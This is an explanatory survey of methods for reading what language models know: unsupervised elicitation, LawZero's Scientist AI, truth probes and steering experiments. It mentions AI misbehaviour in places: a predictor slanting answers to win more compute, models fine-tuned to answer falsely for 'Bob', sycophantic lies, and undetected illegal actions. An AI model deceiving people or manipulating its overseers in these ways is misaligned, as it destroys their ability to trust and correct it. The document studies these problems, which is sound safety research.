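*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains ICM and related methods theoretically as searches for the behaviour that, taken as a whole, is most probable under a pretrained model. It shows that they succeed when the model's initial probabilities closely approximate the process that produces the correct data. People have no direct way to tell whether that condition holds for questions nobody can check.

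In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of ICM make it work. Even examples with random labels help, because they show the model what kind of task it has. A method called *bootstrapping*, which uses much less compute, produced labels about as accurate as ICM's. In bootstrapping, the model labels some examples, then repeatedly relabels them with its previous labels in the prompt. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that such methods may fail where people hold consistent, prominent beliefs that are wrong.

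### Three harder tests

Most evaluations of these methods used tidy data, with equal numbers of true and false examples, a clear answer to every question and nothing more prominent than truth. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, removed these advantages one at a time. They used pretrained Llama 3.1 models with 8 or 70 billion parameters and compared several kinds of method:

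- asking the model directly, with or without randomly labelled examples
- bootstrapping, as a cheap substitute for ICM
- probes trained without labels, by CCS or PCA
- an *easy-to-hard* probe, trained with correct labels on simple comparisons of numbers and then applied to the hard task
- a probe trained on the CCS loss and the easy labels together
- ensembles, which combine 128 or 256 probes and weight them by their agreement with one another or their accuracy on the easy task

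The first test added *prominent features other than truth*. The methods had to choose the correct one of two solutions to a maths problem. A line before the solutions said that a professor favoured one of them, which was picked at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding punctuation to one solution changed most results by less than 5 points, and changing the tense changed most by less than 2. Of these features, the professor's opinion was probably the most prominent to the model.

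The methods did worse on natural data. When the prompt asked whether politicians' statements and similar claims were factually correct, every method except the PCA ensembles gave labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. When it asked whether online comments were sexually explicit, all the methods designed to elicit the answer, including the PCA ensembles but not bootstrapping, gave labels that matched toxicity about as well as explicitness, or better. Canavan and colleagues also tried the cluster-based normalisation on the professor's opinion, but it made no appreciable difference.

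The second test used *unbalanced data*. Someone looking for malicious code, for instance, will mostly have harmless examples. This is a particular problem for CCS. If every claim in the training data is correct, every text ending in "True" is true and every text ending in "False" is false, so subtracting the average of each group should remove the signal for truth along with the signal for the last word. On maths problems, CCS and PCA got much worse when all the training examples were correct. Surprisingly, they did about as well as usual, or better, when all the examples were wrong, although the same reasoning applies.

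The researchers then used sequences of ten computer commands, some of which downloaded and ran a harmful program. When 99% or 100% of the examples were safe, only the easy-to-hard probe, which never uses the unbalanced data, had an AUC above 0.75. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS with balanced data could reach 0.75. Most methods did poorly on this task even with balanced data, which Canavan and colleagues attribute partly to distractions such as the length of the answer.

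The third test included *questions without answers*. The researchers mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions, such as claims about how the law should treat gun ownership. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, wrong ones low scores and opinions something in between. They measured this as

relative confidence = ½ × variance of the maths scores / variance of all the scores

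with equal weight on the two kinds of claim. If half the maths scores are +1, half are −1 and every opinion scores 0, relative confidence is 0.5/0.5, or 100%. If the opinions are also split between +1 and −1, it is 0.5/1, or 50%. Every method scored below 60%, including some with an AUC above 0.8 on the maths. Bootstrapping ended up marking all the liberal opinions as correct. Some of the probes had learned to separate maths from politics, which may be partly the fault of such an artificial mixture.

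No method was reliable on all three tests, and combining methods helped only sometimes. The study did not include fine-tuning on the labels, which gave Wen and colleagues their best results, and it used bootstrapping instead of the full ICM search. It also left out models that deliberately interfere with the search. On the other hand, the researchers used correct answers, which nobody would have in real use, to decide which end of each unsupervised probe's scale meant "true" and to choose which layer to read.

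### Why a failure may go unnoticed

The lack of correct answers also makes these failures hard to detect. A probe that has learned to distinguish "Banana" from "Shed" gives confident, consistent outputs and has a low loss, just as a probe for truth would. Only its accuracy reveals the failure, and measuring accuracy requires the labels that the method was meant to replace.

Good results on ordinary benchmarks don't rule out the problem either. Suppose a company uses one of these methods to check whether an AI system is taking illegal actions that no person would notice. The method may have worked well on maths problems, but the company has no labelled examples of such actions to test it on. Canavan and colleagues point out that the company might discover the method was inadequate only after a catastrophic failure.

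Researchers can look for some failures in advance by adding a distraction at random, as Farquhar and colleagues did with Alice's opinion, and checking whether the labels follow it. They don't need correct answers for this, because they know where they put the distraction. But they have to think of the right distraction, and features already in the data, such as a statement's political leaning or an answer's length, could also mislead a method.

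## Training a predictor to separate facts from what people say

A professor's randomly chosen opinion misled most of the methods that Canavan and colleagues tested. Nothing in the data marked the opinion as a claim that might be wrong. *Scientist AI*, a proposal from LawZero, would use software to mark every such claim before training begins. LawZero is a Montreal nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal in the most detail.

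An ordinary language model learns to predict text, so asking it a question amounts to asking what somebody would write in reply. Scientist AI, proposed by Bengio and colleagues, would learn to explain why people wrote what they did. It would model what caused the claims in its training data, since a claim may reflect the facts, a mistake or a motive.

### From text to probabilities

Software would first rewrite the raw text as statements that are certainly true. A journal article's claim that compound C lowers blood pressure would become a record that a named author claimed this in that journal on that date. The record is true even if the compound does not lower blood pressure. Bengio and colleagues call such a record a *communication act*. Only direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements are written as plain facts, so even a published scientific theory usually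 counts as a communication act.

A component called the *Explainer* then proposes hidden statements that could account for each record. For the article on compound C, it might propose that the author ran a careful trial, or that the manufacturer paid for it. Whenever a record contains a claim X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the hidden statements. The predictor, a neural network, gives each hidden statement a probability, so it has to estimate whether the compound works even if the answer never appears in the data as a fact.

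Training pushes these estimates towards the *Bayesian posterior*, the probability that follows from a set of starting assumptions and all the data. For a statement *y* in a context *x*, with a dataset *D*, it is

Pr(*y* | *x*, *D*) = Pr(*x*, *y* and *D*) / Pr(*x* and *D*)

The probabilities on the right come from the *prior*, which assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world before any data arrive and favours models with short descriptions. Models that predict the data well then become more probable, and the updated probabilities are called the *posterior*. Nobody can calculate the posterior exactly for a dataset this large, so the network has to approximate it. Bengio and colleagues require a training loss that is zero only if every answer equals the posterior.

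Users would then ask questions in the factual form. To get the probability that compound C lowers blood pressure, they would ask about "compound C lowers blood pressure" rather than "an author wrote that compound C lowers blood pressure", which would get a prediction about what people say. The system could answer immediately or average over several sets of explanations, which it could also show to the user.

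### Two authors make the same claim

An invented example shows how much depends on the causal links between sources. Suppose that claim X has a prior probability of 0.3, and that an author will assert it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.4 if it is false. After one assertion, the probability of X is

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.27 / 0.55 ≈ 0.49

Now a second author asserts X too. If she looked into it independently, the factors 0.9 and 0.4 each apply twice:

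(0.3 × 0.9²) / (0.3 × 0.9² + 0.7 × 0.4²) = 0.243 / 0.355 ≈ 0.68

But if she repeats whatever the first author writes, she would have asserted X whether or not it was true, so her assertion adds no evidence and the probability stays at 0.49. If she is equally likely to have investigated or copied, the probability is 0.57.

A thousand copies would also leave the probability at 0.49, while a thousand independent assertions would make X almost certain. The records therefore include authors, dates and places of publication, which help the system work out who may have copied whom. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Bengio gives the example of many people saying that the Earth is flat. The system should find that a shared false belief explains this better than a flat Earth does, given everything else known about the planet.

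### Why training must ignore the effects of predictions

Publishing a prediction can change the outcome. Suppose a bank has a 20% chance of failing if the published forecast is 20%, because its customers stay calm, but a 95% chance if the published forecast is 95%, because they panic. Both forecasts would be accurate, but the 95% forecast would have a lower average squared error, about 0.05 compared with 0.16, because its outcome is more certain. Training that rewarded the accuracy of published forecasts would therefore favour a predictor that caused the panic.

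Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, warns that such a predictor might also slant its answers to persuade engineers to give it more computing power. He would rule out training it on the effects of its answers, whether real or anticipated by the predictor. It would learn from a fixed dataset, and developers could not choose between versions of it based on what happened when people used each version's answers. They could still record those outcomes as ordinary data for a later system.

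The predictor must still be able to forecast the effects of its answers. Bengio and colleagues treat a published answer as an intervention, which can change whether the bank fails tomorrow but not what its accounts show today. A forecast *q* is consistent if it remains the prediction after publication:

*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(publish *q*))

Here *Q* is the predictor's answer, and "do" marks the intervention. When several forecasts are consistent, as with the bank, separate software chooses among them using explicit rules that people can inspect. The same software acts as a guardrail and withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of a specified harm too much.

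This design does not reward the predictor for the effects of its answers, and human approval is one of those effects, so it removes the direct reward for pleasing a rater. It does not determine what the predictor learns to treat as true.

### The formal claims and their conditions

The main accuracy result is that, with enough computation, the predictor will almost never be confident when the posterior does not support that confidence. For example, it will almost never give a probability above 95% when the posterior is below 90%. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers converge on the posterior for nearly all the questions users ask. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption, because such an error would put the predictor more than five percentage points from the posterior. Getting a real network to converge is the hard part. Bengio and colleagues also assume that the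 network will interpret factual statements as people intend, and they support this assumption with informal arguments.

Their safety result limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount, as judged by the posterior. The limit is

Pr(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

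To define *R*, they group possible predictors by their training loss. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

The theorem assumes that *C* is finite, and nobody can calculate either number directly. Bengio and colleagues argue that both should allow a small limit, because serious harm would require many coordinated errors and training doesn't reward that coordination. In one of their examples, serious harm requires a guardrail to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users of a mental-health chatbot. If 1% of predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, only a fraction of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make all 10,000.

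The theorem does not assume that the errors are independent, and in a real network they could be closely related. A single learned habit, such as underrating the harm in messages that sound caring, could cause most of them. Researchers could show that *R* is not small by finding many dangerous predictors with similar losses, but failing to find any would not prove that *R* is small.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the result as a formal case that depends on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee. The case does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor.

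LawZero has not published a trained Scientist AI or any experimental results from one. The 2026 paper lists requirements for rewriting the data but gives no finished algorithm. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components, and in November Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* described the system as still under construction. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the plan includes a rough early version, though the mathematics probably won't apply to it. The full design does not start from a pretrained language model, but Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning one on rewritten data could give some early evidence.

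### What "true" would come to mean

Friedl and colleagues state that their impossibility results also apply to non-agentic systems such as Scientist AI. One of them, Francis Rhys Ward, is also an author of the Scientist AI paper. A predictor without goals can still learn the wrong meaning of "true". If it learned to treat "X is true" as "the people who prepared the data would have accepted X as a verified fact", it would be an evaluation simulator, even with no goal of pleasing anyone.

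The loss that Bengio and colleagues require would rule it out, since only the posterior has a loss of zero. But that requirement covers every question, including those nobody can check, and a practical loss can use only the available records. The original problem of eliciting latent knowledge is whether a practical loss could distinguish the two meanings.

They reply that training would favour the truth because the truth explains more. A single fact about compound C can account for laboratory measurements, articles in several languages and the failure of a rival theory. A hidden statement with a distorted meaning would fit this evidence less well or take longer to describe. This argument is plausible for subjects with plenty of measurements. But where the only evidence is what people say, "experts accept X" may explain the text as well as "X is true", and little would ensure that what the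 predictor treats as true matches the facts.

Bengio acknowledges that few statements will qualify as verified facts. On psychology or history, the data would consist almost entirely of claims. The compulsory hidden statement makes the predictor output a probability on these subjects, but doesn't show whether that probability is right.

In the example of the two authors, suppose instead that the prior for X is 0.7, and that authors assert X with probability 0.4 if it is true and 0.9 if it is false. Every pattern of independent assertions is exactly as likely as before, but two assertions now lower the probability of X from 0.7 to 0.32. The assertions alone therefore cannot show whether these authors tend to be right or wrong, just as the loss in contrast-consistent search cannot show which end of its scale means "true". A prior that people are usually right would help, as would verified facts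 that the same authors had written about. But, as in honesty training, what the predictor learned from those facts would have to carry over to subjects without verified facts.

The explanations could also be wrong. An explanation that leaves out the copying gives X a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.49, even though each step in the calculation is valid. Bengio and colleagues point out that training would penalise explanations whose probabilities contradict one another. This penalty should catch conclusions that do not follow from their stated reasons, but it may not catch an omitted cause.

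They concede that the network could contain beliefs that never appear in words, so they consider the problem of eliciting latent knowledge only partly solved. Bengio said in his talk that he could not completely rule out drift in the meanings of hidden statements. He suggested comparing those meanings with how an ordinary language model uses the same words. This could reveal drift on familiar subjects, but probably not a difference that appears only when people are fooled.

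### Withholding knowledge without lying

Bengio argues that safety requires less than a full solution. The system would answer "true", "false" or "unknown", depending on how close its probability was to 1 or 0. It learns from statements whose truth is certain, so he thinks that at worst it would learn to recognise only what people could deduce, and answer "unknown" to everything else. It might withhold knowledge, but with enough data and computation it would not lie when it expressed high confidence.

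Few questions about future harm have certain answers, so users would ask about the probability instead. The statement "the posterior probability of harm is between 90% and 95%" is either true or false, even if the harm itself is uncertain. A guardrail could then block any action unless it was confident that the probability of harm was low enough. Blocking an action would make the system less useful but not dangerous, as long as doing nothing was safe.

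In Bengio's worst case, the predictor learns what people can correctly deduce, but the same training could produce one that learns to reach the conclusions people find convincing. In the vault example, people fooled by a perfect fake are sure the diamond is still there, so such a predictor would confidently answer "true" instead of "unknown".

The formal guarantee allows this failure because it covers nearly all questions, not every one. If one question in 10,000 concerned a concealed theft, a predictor could be confidently wrong about every theft and still be right on 99.99% of questions. More training should make such errors rarer, but nobody would know which answers were wrong.

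The guarantee also compares the predictor's answers with the posterior, not with the predictor's own beliefs. Bengio and colleagues accept that the network might work something out in its hidden layers without revealing it in its answers, and that this would not violate their condition. A predictor that reported the posterior perfectly could also be wrong about the theft if the data contained no sign of it, and that would be an honest mistake.

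Bengio and colleagues propose testing the distinction between claims and facts by asking about the same statement in both forms and checking that the factual answers stay the same under paraphrase and translation. A more demanding experiment would use a common belief that the researchers know to be false. They would remove every correction from the training data, keep the measurements that contradict the belief, and ask about it in the factual form. If the system confidently answered "true", it would have learned what people find convincing.

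## Reading truth from a model's activations

A network's hidden layers may contain information that its answers leave out. The most direct way to look for this information is to train a supervised truth probe on statements known to be true or false. Unlike contrast-consistent search, this method requires correct labels.

### How to build a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, follow the usual recipe:

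1. Write equal numbers of clearly true and clearly false statements, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Run each one through the model and record the activations at one layer, at the last token. (Tokens are the words, parts of words and punctuation marks that a model processes in order.) A model can't look ahead, so its activations can reflect the whole statement only at the end.
3. Subtract the average of all the recorded activations.
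4. Find the weighted sum of the activations that best separates true statements from false ones.
5. Test it on statements left out of the training, preferably on new topics or in a new form.

The probe's estimate that a statement is true is

*p* = σ(*w* · (*h* − μ))

where *h* is the statement's activations, μ is the average, *w* is the list of weights, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights can be pictured as an arrow in the space of possible activations. This arrow is the *truth direction*. The further a statement's activations lie along it, the more confident the probe is that the statement is true.

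Suppose a layer had only two numbers, averaging (3, 1) for true statements and (1, 0) for false ones. The arrow from the false average to the true one is (2, 1), and the overall average is (2, 0.5). A new statement with activations (2.6, 0.4) differs from the overall average by (0.6, −0.1). Weighting those differences by the arrow's numbers gives 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.1, and σ(1.1) is about 0.75. The main model Poulis and colleagues studied, Llama 3.1 8B, has 4,096 numbers at each position in a layer.

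This example uses the difference between the two averages as the direction. The more common method, logistic regression, adjusts the weights to fit the labels as well as possible. Marks and Tegmark (2023) point out in *The Geometry of Truth* that if another feature partly overlaps with truth in the activations, logistic regression tilts the direction to avoid interference from that feature. The probe then separates the training statements well, but its direction no longer matches the model's own representation of truth.

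The choice of layer also matters. Early layers mostly represent wording, and the last ones prepare the next word of output, so researchers usually use the middle layers. No layer is best for every kind of statement. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes classified simple statements about cities almost perfectly from the fourth of 32 layers, but they could read arithmetic only from much later layers.

### The first truth probes

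Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, collected 6,084 sentences on six topics, including animals, companies and chemical elements. They trained a probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning facts about one subject. Their probe was a small neural network rather than a weighted sum. Its accuracy at the best layer averaged 71% for OPT-6.7B, an early open model from Meta, and 83% for Llama 2 7B.

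OPT was right about 54% of the time when asked directly, with a few worked examples in the prompt. It tended to favour "true" whatever the statement, so Azaria and Mitchell compared each answer with its average leaning towards "true" instead of with even odds. The probe still did much better, but it failed when Levinstein and Herrmann added "not" to the statements.

Marks and Tegmark responded with simpler statements in more varied forms. The statements covered city locations, the meanings of Spanish words and comparisons of numbers, and some were negated or joined in pairs by "and" or "or". In the larger Llama 2 models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers correctly classified more than 95% of the statements about Spanish words. The two subjects share almost no vocabulary, so this is good evidence that the probes detected something more general than a topic.

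### Models that are wrong only for Bob

The models in these experiments had no incentive to answer falsely. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained models to sometimes do so. They fine-tuned eight open models, with up to 12 billion parameters, on each of 12 sets of questions. They trained each model to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". In the addition task, for instance, the model had to accept a sum for Bob only if its first digit was one too high.

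The researchers trained their probes on Alice's questions and tested them on Bob's. On Alice's questions, the correct answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. On Bob's questions, where the two differ, probes in the middle layers mostly still gave the correct answer, while some in later layers switched to Bob's answer.

Mallen and colleagues measured success as the share of a gap that the probe closed:

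recovery = (probe's AUC − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The floor is the AUC of a probe trained to give Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUC of a probe trained on correct answers to Alice's questions. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. In a harder test, the researchers trained probes on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The floor was 0.53 and the ceiling was 0.87. The best method reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap.

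This is encouraging because the probes had to handle harder questions and untruthful answers at once. But Bob's mistakes followed simple rules, and the researchers had mostly taught them by adding a small adapter to a model that already had the relevant knowledge. When they retrained the whole network instead, the best method's recovery fell from 76% to 69%, though this comparison left out the largest model. A model that learned to mislead people over a long training run might store its knowledge differently.

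### A model that answers yes to everything

When a probe outperforms a model's own answers, the model seems to have knowledge that its answers don't show. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) examined how much of that knowledge is really hidden.

The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model with 0.6 billion parameters, a list of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. The other half differed from a valid conclusion by one change of meaning, such as swapping which of two things a claim was about. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was 50%. It also answered YES to another 503 invalid conclusions, and to all of the original 1,200 when the researchers reversed the order of the options.

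The questions came from 30 logical structures. Villuri and colleagues trained a probe on 29 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each structure. Using the model's activations, the probe distinguished valid arguments from invalid ones with an AUC of 0.96, even though the model's answers did not distinguish them.

So did its output probabilities. The researchers calculated a margin for each question:

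margin = log Pr(YES) − log Pr(NO)

The model outputs YES when the margin is above zero. All 1,200 margins were above zero, by an average of 4.6 standard deviations, but valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones. The margin had an AUC of 0.89 without any probe or training, so the model ranked the conclusions fairly well, but a threshold of zero was far too low to separate valid from invalid ones.

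Raising the threshold for a YES from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. A conclusion with a margin of 2.5, for example, now got a NO. The researchers tested each of the 30 structures with a threshold chosen on the other 29. Setting the threshold at the median margin worked equally well and required knowing only that half the conclusions were valid.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had much the same effect. It moved the average margin to almost exactly zero, left the ranking mostly unchanged and produced 81% accuracy. Letting the model reason at length raised accuracy to 90%, about the same as the probe's, so reasoning probably did more than shift the threshold.

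Larger models made fewer of these mistakes, but their written answers were still not always a good guide to what they had worked out.

| | 0.6B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the written answers | 50.0% | 93.2% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy with a corrected threshold | 81.0% | 92.7% | 94.2% |
| AUC of the margin | 0.887 | 0.979 | 0.980 |
| AUC of the probe | 0.964 | 0.989 | 0.989 |

The 8B model did worse than the 4B model because 113 of its responses contained neither YES nor NO. The probe's advantage over the margin shrank from 0.076 to about 0.01. The probe was right on 63% of the 82 questions that the 4B model got wrong.

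The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already answered YES to nearly everything, so the bad threshold didn't come from training the model to please people. The threshold also depended heavily on the prompt. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from the threshold, with a rank correlation of −0.93.

### Three reasons for a useless answer

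When a model's answers are no better than guessing, Villuri and colleagues use the margin and the probe to distinguish three cases.

| Case | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly set threshold | High | High | Correcting the threshold |
| Knowledge only the internals reveal | About 0.5 | High | Reading the internals |
| No knowledge | Low | Low | Nothing |

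Qwen3-0.6B mostly fit the first case, with a little of the second. The quirky models are closer to the second. On Bob's hard questions the floor was an AUC of 0.53, and Mallen and colleagues report similar results for the models' own outputs. AUC depends only on how the answers rank, so changing the threshold could not have recovered the truth from those outputs. Probes may therefore be most useful for models that have learned to answer falsely.

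Another failure, not shown in the table, occurred when the researchers asked for "A" or "B" instead of a meaningful word. The margin's AUC for the 4B model fell as low as 0.03, which means the margin ranked almost every pair backwards. A new threshold can't fix that either.

Careless probing could also make the third case look like the second. If invalid conclusions sound odd, a probe can detect the oddness even when the model doesn't represent whether the argument is valid. To check, the researchers removed the premises and left only the conclusion. The probe's AUC fell from 0.96 to 0.82, which means much of its success didn't depend on the premises. For conclusions that differed only in who did what to whom, the AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.59, so there the probe must have relied mainly on how the model had processed the premises.

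A second task removed the problem. An ant moves around a grid, and the model has to judge whether a stated final position is right. Every wrong position was the correct answer to some other question, so the position alone did not indicate whether it was right, and a probe given only the position scored exactly 0.50. For paths of four to six moves, the margin scored 0.54 and the probe 0.58, which suggests that the model could not follow the path. For two or three moves, the margin scored 0.59 and the probe 0.70, so the model had worked out part of the answer and expressed only some of what it had worked out.

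The tasks were artificial and in English, and no model had more than 8 billion parameters. The method also needs a fixed set of possible answers. When the models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than a probe did. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which a reader can recognize from the text alone.

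### Comparing probes with output probabilities

To show hidden knowledge, a probe therefore has to be more accurate than the model's output probabilities, not just its final answer. Claims of hidden knowledge often rest on a comparison with the final answer alone. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) found that a linear model trained on a few dozen labelled examples of activations often estimated economic statistics better than the language model's text did. Vera (2026), in *Intention Collapse*, found informative activations alongside poor answers to multiple-choice questions, but did not record the probability of each option. A bias towards particular options could explain some of the difference.

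On ordinary factual questions, probes mostly do worse than the model's own answer probabilities. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on three multiple-choice benchmarks. It compared a truth direction, found from 50 labelled questions, with the probabilities the model gave to the answer letters. The direction did worse in all 36 combinations of model and benchmark, by 3.4 to 26 percentage points.

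The direction did beat another common baseline, the probability of each answer's full text, in 34 of the 36 cases. That baseline is weak because, as Azaria and Mitchell noted, the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length and how common its words are. This may partly explain why Gekhman and colleagues found that probes beat output probabilities by so much, since their questions had open-ended answers.

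Another approach is to predict errors from everything visible in the output, then measure how much the activations improve the prediction. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the prompt, the answer, the model's probabilities and the agreement between repeated answers. Adding activations raised AUC by about 0.004 when the model had to recall cybersecurity codes, and by about 0.039 on multiple-choice questions. The first gain could not have been much larger, because knowing which code was involved was enough to predict most errors. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, found that controlling for the output's confidence removed an average of 60% of the probe signal across 14 models, and that the rest was not available from the output.

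The results were very different on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. The direction found by Armstrong and colleagues outperformed the output in 11 of the 12 models, by as much as 41 points. It had no advantage in Qwen2.5-14B, and the researchers suggest that the outputs of larger models catch up. Still, the direction helped most on questions that people tend to get wrong, where a model's answers are least trustworthy.

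### What else a probe may detect

A probe that seems to detect truth may instead be detecting *plausibility*, because true sentences are often more likely to appear in text. Marks and Tegmark found that for statements placing a city in a country, truth and the probability assigned by Llama 2 70B had a correlation of 0.85. For the negated statements it was −0.63, since "France" is a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in" even though it makes the statement false. Probes trained to detect likely text did worse than chance at identifying true statements where plausibility and truth were negatively correlated. A truth probe that works on both kinds of statement must therefore be detecting more than plausibility.

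Wording can also mislead a probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) measured how well a classifier could do on Marks and Tegmark's data from the words alone. Its accuracy was close to chance on most of the datasets. After training on statements about cities and their negations, it scored 50% on negated statements about Spanish words, where the published probes had scored 96% and 99%.

Results on reversed comparisons were much less reassuring. A classifier trained on the words of "larger than" statements got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because it had learned to associate a big number at the start with truth. The published probe for Llama 2 13B got only 7% right, so it had probably learned something similar. The probe for the 70B model got 55%. Poulis and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where probes trained on plain statements about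 cities ranked nearly all the negated ones backwards. The problem disappeared in the middle layers.

A probe that predicts whether a model will answer correctly may only detect how difficult the question is. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations improved these predictions by at most about three percentage points over features of the prompt, such as the category of question. The paper points out that whether an answer is correct depends on the world as well as the model, so the model need not represent correctness anywhere.

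*Common opinion* is the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. Marks and Tegmark used only uncontroversial statements and concede that they can't distinguish "true" from "commonly believed". Results from TruthfulQA suggest that this distinction matters. Armstrong and colleagues found that the directions from the three factual benchmarks agreed with one another but were nearly perpendicular to the one from TruthfulQA. They interpret the first group as detecting which answer the model had decided to give. The TruthfulQA direction kept 96% of its accuracy when built from the answers alone. That accuracy could partly reflect the answers' style, but the direction also worked on plain true and false statements, so it seems to have captured some of the answers' truth.

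### The training data as a bet

Many directions can separate the true training statements from the false ones, and these directions may classify other statements differently. The choice of training statements therefore affects which direction the probe finds and where it keeps working, but researchers can't be sure of either in advance.

Marks and Tegmark got probes that generalised better by training them on statements together with their opposites. In that data, a feature such as "these two things go together" predicts the wrong label half the time, so a probe is less likely to learn it instead of truth. But researchers have to think of such a feature before they can choose data that rules it out.

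A probe trained on simple statements can fail on harder ones about the same subject. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple facts about cities, and these did badly on claims that exactly two of five listed cities were in a given country. A probe trained on the same kind of claim about two cities scored an AUC of 0.57 on lists of five, while one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. The activations therefore contained the information, but training on the easier examples had found the wrong direction. Even adding "Is the following correct?" before a statement changed the direction, by almost 90 degrees in some layers.

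Probes can also miss the cases that people most want to catch. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that probes transferred well between most kinds of truth, from definitions to ethics, but failed on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear. Post-training had moved these lies further from the other kinds in the model's activations. Probes trained on all the kinds together performed well, so a shared direction existed, but the researchers needed labelled examples of the sycophantic lies to find it.

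Interpretability therefore also depends on generalisation, but it has some advantages over training the model to be honest. A linear probe can only find what the network already represents in a simple form, and fitting the probe doesn't change the model, so the model doesn't learn to satisfy anyone.

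## Testing whether the belief that was read causes the answer

A probe can show that a network contains some information, but the network may never use it. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model with an added neuron that outputs −1 when the subject of a sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so nothing later in the network receives its value. A probe could read the subject's gender from this neuron perfectly, but reversing the neuron's value or deleting the neuron would not change the text the model writes.

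A neuron could track truth without affecting what the model says or does. Such a neuron wouldn't be a belief, because a belief has to help cause that behavior. To find out whether a state affects the answer, researchers have to change the state and see whether the answer changes.

### Adding or removing a direction

The weakest tests change the activations along a single direction, such as the truth direction that a probe has found. In *steering*, researchers add some amount of the direction, and in *ablation* they remove it. If *h* is the list of activations and *v* is a direction of length 1, the new activations are

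steering: *h* + α*v*

ablation: *h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

For a layer with only two numbers, let *h* be (3, 4) and *v* be (1, 0). Steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and ablation gives (0, 4).

If ablating a truth direction makes a model's answers worse, the model was probably using something along that direction. If the answers don't change, the model may not need the direction, or other parts of the network may have compensated for its removal. Steering shows that a direction can influence the answer, but not that it normally does. For example, a direction that only makes the word "true" more likely would pass a steering test even though it carried no information about the claim.

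### Steering between Paris and New York

In *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models*, Steinmetz Yalon, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) used steering to test whether a model's internal beliefs guide its choices. They suggested a wrong answer to Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B before asking each question. For example, they might tell a model, citing the BBC, that New York is the capital of France, and then ask it to name the capital. The models reasoned in writing before they answered.

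The researchers defined a belief as a representation of a concept that forms in response to the input and influences what the model computes next. In this example, the competing beliefs are the representations of Paris and New York. This definition is looser than the one used so far, since a model may represent New York only to reject it.

To measure a belief's strength, they took the activations from one point in the reasoning and inserted them into a separate run of the same model, in place of the "x" in "Sure, I'll tell you about x". If the model then wrote about Paris, they counted Paris as present at that point. They repeated this across many layers and positions and calculated how often each answer appeared. The *dominance difference* is the correct answer's share minus the wrong answer's, so it is positive when the correct answer appeared more often. The table gives the median for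 300 factual questions.

| What the prompt adds to the question | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| A mention of the wrong answer in an unrelated statement | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| The wrong answer, from an anonymous Reddit post | −0.22 | 0.27 |
| The wrong answer, from a reliable source such as an encyclopedia | −0.40 | 0.20 |
| The wrong answer, and an instruction to trust the model's own knowledge | −0.01 | 0.26 |
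| The wrong answer, and an instruction to defer to the user | −0.49 | 0.12 |

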